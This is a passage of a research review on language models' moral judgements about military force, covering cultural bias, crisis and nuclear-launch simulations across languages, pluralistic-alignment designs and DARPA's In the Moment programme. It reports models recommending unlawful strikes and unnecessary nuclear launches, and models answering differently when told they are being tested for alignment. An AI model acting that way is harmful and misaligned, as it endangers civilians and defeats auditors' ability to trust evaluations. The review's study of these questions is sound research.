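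Political violence is the survey topic closest to war. People almost everywhere reject it, but the model's answers were more tolerant of it and differed more between countries than people's do. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues likewise found their largest average error on this topic, 0.95 on a scale two points long. "Political violence" could mean a riot or an assassination, and Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depend on how it interprets the term. An army could not assume that a model's answers will match even a very widespread human view about violence.

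### Where a Western tilt could come from

Researchers usually give three possible reasons why language models express some people's moral views more than others'. Models learn mainly from English text, much of it American. Developers then train them on feedback from people who rate their answers, which may pass on the raters' values. Safety training also teaches models to refuse or soften answers on subjects that developers consider sensitive.

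The best evidence that training text alone can skew a model's values comes from GPT-3, which had little other training and learned from text that was more than 93% English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Summaries of United Nations documents mostly preserved the values in the originals, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording.

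Johnson and colleagues chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so they can show that such shifts happen but not how often. OpenAI was already adding filters, and the researchers noticed that the model's answers improved between June and July. Still, the tilt existed before extensive feedback training, so that training cannot explain it.

To trace the influence of training text directly, Farid and colleagues gave 75 English cases to OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and searched that data for passages that shared phrases with its answers. Most of the passages were only loosely similar in meaning to the answers, scoring 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 would be a match. They conclude that the model had generalised from its sources and not copied them, but passages that had no influence on the answers could score just as low. Because all the cases were in English,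 the test also cannot explain why answers differ between languages.

Safety training affects what researchers measure. When Jin and colleagues altered four open models to refuse less, the models' choices moved closer to people's. This suggests that safety training had moved the models' choices away from people's, but not that it had made them more like those of people in the West.

The evidence on raters is weaker still. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier crisis simulation in which the only model without feedback training escalated more than the others. Feedback may therefore restrain models, but a model without it is also worse at following instructions, and the simulation did not test whose culture the restraint came from. To separate the causes, researchers could save a copy of one model after each stage of training and ask every copy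 the same questions in several languages, but none of these studies did. On present evidence, English text is enough to produce a tilt, but it is unknown how much the later stages add or remove.

### Language models in military planning

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American military programmes up to July 2025 that use or probably use language models. Thunderforge, for example, is meant to draft operations plans and simulate alternatives for commands in the Pacific and Europe, under human oversight. Scale AI adapted a Llama model to propose courses of action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI won contracts in June and July 2025. These contracts don't show how often officers follow a model's suggestions.

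Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 led opposing countries and chose targets. All three attacked civilian objects, which the rule of distinction forbids. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a ministry's choice of model also affects the danger to civilians. Expected civilian casualties per strike rose as the crises went on. Changing the region of the conflict made no significant difference. These were ordinary commercial models, and versions adapted for an army might behave differently.

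In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Models small enough to run on equipment in the field recommended unlawful actions in nearly 70% of cases. Having a model write out its reasoning first reduced violations. Experts in military law decided which answers were lawful. This works well for judging an attack on a hospital but less well for judging proportionality, on which they disagree widely.

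### The same crisis in different languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models from early 2026 and varied the language, which neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues had done. Each model advised an imaginary country in the last round of a game over a scarce resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy its opponent and win the game at once, with no retaliation. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, without mentioning civilians or ethics. Touchent ran three versions, with the country losing, level or already winning, 30 times each in four languages.

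When the country was already winning, a launch was unnecessary. These are the percentages of runs in which six of the models launched anyway:

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
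| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

The other three models launched at least 87% of the time in every language. Touchent emphasises that Japanese made some models more cautious. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. But the table also shows that Gemini Pro launched about half the time in English and every time in French and Portuguese, so an army that had tested it only in English would have underestimated the danger.

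Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings shaped what the models learned from Japanese text. Claude did refer to moral duty and to millions of lives more often when reasoning in Japanese. But the Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning, so the link to the bombings remains a guess. Claude translated the prompts, which may have changed their tone, although Gemini Pro also became more cautious in Japanese.

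A further experiment changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet was told to reason. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. This is good evidence that translating the prompt was not the whole cause. Without any instruction about reasoning, the same English prompt had led to a launch in 40% of runs. Adding one English sentence therefore raised the rate by 53 percentage points, a larger change than the 40-point drop from translating the original prompt into Japanese.

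An earlier experiment, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025), gave five models the same border dispute in English and French. The models chose the most aggressive of three options in 12 of 245 French answers and in none of the 240 English ones. They negotiated in 46% of the English answers and 32% of the French. The models were thus more aggressive in French here, while in Touchent's game French made Claude Sonnet more cautious and Gemini Pro less cautious. Switching to French doesn't seem to give models a fixed set of "French" moral views.

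In Payne's experiment, wording mattered more than language. The models matched the opponent's pressure 75% of the time when the English prompt described the dispute as a threat of loss, but only 32% of the time when it described the same odds as a chance of gain. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other work in which rerunning the same crisis prompt changed the decision.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, most of them recent as of mid-2026, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of high and low values for the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with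 human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

The added sentence also changed which facts counted most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. This happened mainly because success and public support lost influence, as the relative weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An auditor who announces a test's purpose may therefore record priorities that the model does not apply in ordinary use, and should run the same cases without the announcement.

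Touchent and Payne come closest to testing moral judgements about force across languages, but neither compares models with people or uses a case like those an auditor of a strike would face. No study appears to have described a lawful target with civilians nearby, asked models in several languages how many civilian deaths would be excessive, and compared their answers with those of people who speak the languages. Researchers could run such a study by translating an existing scenario, Statman and colleagues' attack on a military headquarters. They could write several versions in each language to separate the effect of language from that of phrasing, then give them to current models and to officers from the countries concerned.

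## Can one system respect many moral views?

Suppose researchers ran such a study and found a model whose answers in each language matched those of the local officers. The officers would still disagree with one another, so an army would have to decide which of them the model should follow. Some designers hope to avoid that decision by building systems that represent many moral views at once. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model could do this. It could present every reasonable answer, give each answer as often as people in some population would, or adopt the values of a chosen person or group.

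A chatbot can answer a moral question with a paragraph for each view, but a weapon has to either fire or hold fire. Holding fire also leads to deaths if the target is a rocket store that the enemy uses every night.

### Presenting every reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues call the first design Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked about the rocket store beside the clinic, such a model would set out the cases for striking, waiting and withdrawing. It would leave out bombing the clinic to kill the patients, which almost everyone condemns.

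Earlier systems of this kind consulted several models and used another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to produce the combined answer itself. In a decision-support system, such a model could show an officer an objection that nobody in the room had raised.

An autonomous weapon has no reader to weigh a list of views, so its engineers would also need a rule for turning the list into an action. A cautious rule would allow it to fire only if every reasonable view permits it, which means the strictest view would determine the outcome. In Statman and colleagues' experiment, roughly a third of the American public would allow an attack on a military headquarters only if no civilians died. If the engineers count that view as reasonable, the weapon can never fire near civilians, and if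 they exclude it, they have taken a side in the moral disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the window of reasonable views is hard to define, and that a badly drawn one gives fringe views more weight than they deserve.

### Matching a population

In the second design, if 60% of the reference population would strike, the model recommends striking 60% of the time. A weapon using this model might, by chance, destroy one vehicle and spare an identical one beside it, and an auditor would find no difference between them to explain the decision. Sorensen and colleagues advise against this kind of randomness where people need tight control over a model's behaviour.

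They recommend the design for simulating public opinion, and an army could use it to estimate how much officers would disagree about a strike. But the usual training of chat models seems to make the estimate less accurate. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers before and after that training, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Llama 2, and nearly all the other models they tested also moved further from the survey answers. Trained models tend to concentrate on a few answers, so a commander who gets the same reply from a chat model ten times has no evidence that people agree.

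### Weighting moral theories by credence

Philosophers have a different proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend treating moral theories somewhat like rival forecasts. Each theory *t* gives every option *o* a score *v*, and the decision-maker multiplies the scores by the credences *c* and adds them up:

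$$E(o) = \sum_t c_t \, v_t(o)$$

Suppose theory A, with a credence of 0.6, scores a strike at +10, and theory B, with a credence of 0.4, scores it at −10. Both score holding fire at 0. The strike's weighted score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so the weapon fires.

Doubling theory B's scale changes its score for the strike to −20. The strike's total is then 6 − 8 = −2, so the weapon holds fire, even though nobody has changed their mind about the strike or either theory. The verdict flips once B's scale exceeds one and a half times its original size, and there may be no fact about which size is right. If A counts lives saved and B counts violations of patients' rights, neither theory provides a way to convert one into the other.

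One solution in the same literature is to rescale each theory's scores so that every theory's scores vary by the same amount. Firing then scores +1 and holding −1 under theory A, the scores are reversed under theory B, and doubling B's original scale makes no difference. With a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, firing gets 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. But when there are only two options, all theories that favour the same option give the same pair of scores, so the option with more credence behind it is always chosen. The weapon would fire even if the strike were barely better than waiting under A and an atrocity under B.

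Without such an adjustment, a theory with extreme scores can decide the outcome even when its credence is low. If a theory with a credence of only 0.01 scores the strike at −10,000, it contributes −100 to the sum, which far outweighs A's +6. That would stop the weapon from firing, but a theory that scored victory at +10,000 could make it fire at almost anything.

Because all these numbers are in the software, an auditor can read the credences and scales, change them and run the case again. But somebody still has to justify the 0.6, and no experiment can measure how likely a moral theory is to be true.

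### A spectrum of fifteen theories

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, built software that describes a moral case without giving a verdict on it. The software places the case on a triangle whose corners are consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (judging them by duties and rights) and virtue ethics (judging them by character). Each case gets a number for each corner, and the three numbers add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software then picks the best fit among 15 narrower theories, five for each corner, including act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and Confucian virtue ethics.

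The researchers assembled 450 cases, 30 for each narrow theory, mainly from online discussion forums. The software named the intended theory 88.89% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about one time in 15. Without the triangle scores, it was right 85.56% of the time. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases. If that was the size, the triangle scores added three correct answers. DeepSeek V3, a language model, produced the triangle scores and wrote some of the cases, so the software may have learned DeepSeek's idea of each theory.

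These numbers don't determine whether to fire. One officer might favour the strike because it would save more lives this week, and another might oppose it because losing the clinic would lead to more deaths over the year. Both reason as consequentialists, so their arguments belong at the same corner. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not resolve conflicts between theories. They suggest that users could select one theory to supply the verdict, but users would then have to choose between theories, which the spectrum seemed to let them avoid.

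They also suggest passing uncertain cases to a human. But the software was more than 70% confident in its answer for only about 15% of cases, so an army that used 70% as its threshold would have to refer the other 85%, which a weapon without a radio link could not do. Its confidence is also about which theory fits the case. The software could be very confident that a plan to kill a few patients to save many soldiers is utilitarian, and the plan could still be wrong.

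### Juries and votes

Another approach is to model people instead of theories. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury", in which each member gives every option a score and a formula combines them. One family of formulas is

$$\text{combined score} = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,k} + s_2^{\,k} + \dots + s_n^{\,k}}{n}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad k = 1 - \alpha$$

where *n* is the number of jurors, each *s* is one juror's score and α controls how much weight the lowest scores get. (When α is exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean.) Suppose ten jurors all give holding fire 5 out of 10. Nine give the strike 8, and the tenth, who lives beside the target, gives it 1.

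| α | Combined score for the strike | Combined score for holding fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 7.3 | 5 | Fire |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5 | Fire |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5 | Hold fire |
| Extremely large (the lowest score) | 1 | 5 | Hold fire |

The jurors' opinions are the same in every row. Whoever selects the jury decides whether to include the neighbour, and whoever sets α decides how much the neighbour's objection counts. Sorensen and colleagues add that people's scores may not be comparable, since one juror's 8 may reflect no more enthusiasm than another's 6.

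A vote avoids that difficulty because it needs only yes or no. But it can separate a group's verdict from its reasons, as Christian List and Philip Pettit explained in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). Suppose three judges agree that an attack is permissible only if the target is military and the expected harm is not excessive:

| | Is the target military? | Is the harm not excessive? | Is the attack permissible? |
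|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the attack, so the majority's reasons cannot explain its verdict. List and Pettit proved that no voting method can guarantee a consistent result on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent opinions, treats the judges equally, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

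If a weapon relied on three models, each trained on the judgements of a different group, its engineers would have to decide whether the models vote on the conditions for an attack or on the attack itself. Suppose two models classify the target as military and two classify the harm as acceptable, but only one does both. If the models vote on the conditions, the weapon fires, although two of the three would rule out the attack. If they vote on the attack, the weapon holds fire, but a log of the majority results would read "military target, acceptable harm, attack forbidden", which an investigator might mistake for a software fault. The log would make sense only if it recorded each model's reasons separately.

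### Steering to a chosen set of values

Sorensen and colleagues' remaining design gives a definite answer because somebody has chosen the values beforehand. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Kitware, described in *Steerable Pluralism*. A user sets a target value between 0 and 1 for each of six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model then scores each option on the same concerns and gives its reasons, and a simple calculation picks the option whose scores are closest to the targets.

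Suppose the model considers only two of the concerns, and scores striking beside the clinic at 0.3 for care and 0.8 for loyalty, and waiting at 0.8 for care and 0.4 for loyalty. If a commander's profile is 0.8 for care and 0.5 for loyalty, its distance is 0.58 from striking and 0.10 from waiting, so the system recommends waiting. If the profile is 0.4 for care and 0.9 for loyalty, the distances are 0.14 and 0.64, so the system recommends striking.

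An auditor can inspect every step of this calculation, but choosing the option closest to the profile can penalise a plan for showing more care than the profile specifies. If care were the only concern and the profile were 0.5, a plan that scored 0.4 would beat one that scored 0.9. A targeting system would need a rule that never penalises a plan for sparing more civilians.

Steering is also imprecise so far. On a benchmark of everyday moral questions, the best version picked the right answer 58.9% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The largest model tested was a version of Llama 3.3, so newer ones may do better. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds that models can reach similar accuracy through very different reasoning, so an army that checked only a system's recommendations might not notice that it applied the wrong values.

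A system that can follow any profile can also follow a terrible one. Adams and colleagues tested theirs with every concern set to 0, and warn that malicious users could steer models in the same way. Sorensen and colleagues accept that somebody has to decide which values to allow.

### DARPA's In the Moment programme

DARPA is funding research on whether people will hand decisions to a system that shares their values. When it announced the In the Moment programme, DARPA (2022) noted that two seasoned military leaders facing the same battlefield scenario may decide differently. The researchers therefore match an algorithm to a particular trusted decision-maker rather than looking for one right answer.

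The researchers began with medical triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. A participant responds to a series of difficult cases, and the researchers use the responses to measure attributes such as how strongly the person favours saving the most lives. They then show the participant the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, some of them algorithms with similar attributes, and ask how much the participant would trust each one.

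*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of how matching can change a decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted model treats the thief first. When the same model is steered towards rewarding people who deserve help, it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics and found no significant link between similarity and trust. In a later study with clearer cases, similarity predicted trust for one attribute, the preference for saving more lives, but not for the other, which concerned patients' later quality of life. Both links became significant when the researchers changed how they measured the attributes and reanalysed the same data. Because the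 new measure was applied to old data, the result needs to be tested on new data.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report stronger results from 64 military medical staff, who delegated to an algorithm matched to them rather than an unadjusted one 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85% as the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%. But the staff had to pick one of the two algorithms, so the result does not show that they wanted to delegate at all. The correlation between similarity and trust was only 0.22 to 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

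The programme also tested how explanations affect trust. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage cases to 263 civilians without medical training. Some saw an explanation of each choice, some could open one with a button, and some got none. When the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. According to the paper's summary, they helped most when people already agreed with the choice, but in its estimates they helped less in those cases, and that difference could easily be chance.

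A medic's trust in an algorithm that shares the medic's values is a poor guide to whether its decisions are good. McVay and colleagues measure, among other attributes, how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. An algorithm matched to a medic who breaks that rule would break it too, and the medic would probably trust it more for doing so.

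The same could happen with decisions about force. Cohn and colleagues suggest extending the method to rules of engagement. A system matched to an American officer from Statman and colleagues' experiment might then recommend an attack that one matched to an Israeli officer would reject, and each officer might trust their own system more. Cohn and colleagues warn that matching can amplify personal biases, and say that military doctrine and ethical standards should limit it.

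Kitware reports that the second phase began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions without a human in the loop, and adds cybersecurity to triage. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), a study in that field, found that values built in through training rewards failed when the simulation grew larger, and that adjusting the agent's choices during use worked better. The UK used the programme's methods in its own trials with medics in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the British defence laboratory Dstl in March 2026, gives no results.

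Even if a system's values matched a person's well on triage, that would not justify delegating all other decisions to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a person's values differ from a system's, delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the difference is extremely small.

### Who may choose the values?

Each of these designs has a setting that can determine whether the weapon fires, such as the edge of the window, the scale of a theory, the value of α or the profile. The deploying state has the most obvious claim to choose this setting, because international humanitarian law makes it responsible for what its forces do, and it can hardly answer for values it did not control. But the state is also a party to the war, so it has an interest in setting a high limit on civilian deaths, and its voters do not live near the target.

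Allies have a claim to have their moral views considered when they supply the aircraft, the bases or the intelligence. In NATO, a national representative known as a "red card holder" can already refuse to let that country's forces take part in a strike. The representative can object to a named target, but would need to see the shared software's settings to object to a limit programmed into it.

Developers influence a system's values even when nobody asks them to, because a language model acquires moral leanings in training. They can also refuse to supply a system. *When Disagreement Matters* examines such conflicts in national security and identifies three ways they go wrong: a company exercises a private veto, the market absorbs its dissent, or its red lines fail to bind whoever deploys the system. One of the paper's cases is Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven system. Google decided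 in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and other companies continued the work. The paper concludes that a model's behaviour matters less than it seems unless disagreement reaches a forum with the authority to settle it.

The people at risk have the strongest moral claim, since they may die as a result, but an army cannot consult enemy civilians before each strike. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offers a way to take account of people who disagree in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The central argument is roughly this:

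1. People hold different moral views, and nobody can prove one of them to everyone else's satisfaction.
2. Building one group's view into powerful AI would impose it on people who reasonably reject it.
3. People who disagree about morality may still agree on a fair way to choose principles.

Therefore, designers should look for principles that people could accept as fairly chosen, without first having to discover the true morality.

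Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. One is to look for those that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. These support a ban on targeting civilians but don't settle how many civilian deaths a strike on a headquarters could justify. Another is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be a patient in the clinic, a soldier under fire or a villager would surely want the commander to check who is inside. But someone who feared the worst outcome would allow fewer deaths than someone who wanted the best average chance of survival, so the disagreement about α would remain. A third way is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method, but List and Pettit's result shows how that can fail.

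Joseph Raz raised a deeper objection to Rawls in *Facing Diversity* (1990) that also applies to Gabriel's argument. Anyone who recommends a principle as fair is claiming that it really is fair, and people may reject that moral claim. Gabriel could reply that people often agree about fairness when they agree about little else. That is plausible for citizens who share a parliament, but less so in war, where the two sides may disagree about whose lives should count equally.

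Fair procedures are still possible before a war, when no government knows which of its towns will be near a target. Treaty talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons come closest to this, because they include both states that might be bombed and states that might do the bombing. But the convention works by consensus, so the states most likely to use autonomous weapons can block any limit on them.

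At the least, a state that builds a limit on civilian deaths into a weapon could disclose it, so that allies, courts and the people at risk could object. But armies have a serious reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew that a weapon would not fire when more than 20 civilian deaths were expected could keep 21 civilians beside every rocket store. The state could show the limit only to inspectors with security clearance, but then the people who live beside the rocket store would not learn what risk the army had accepted on their behalf.
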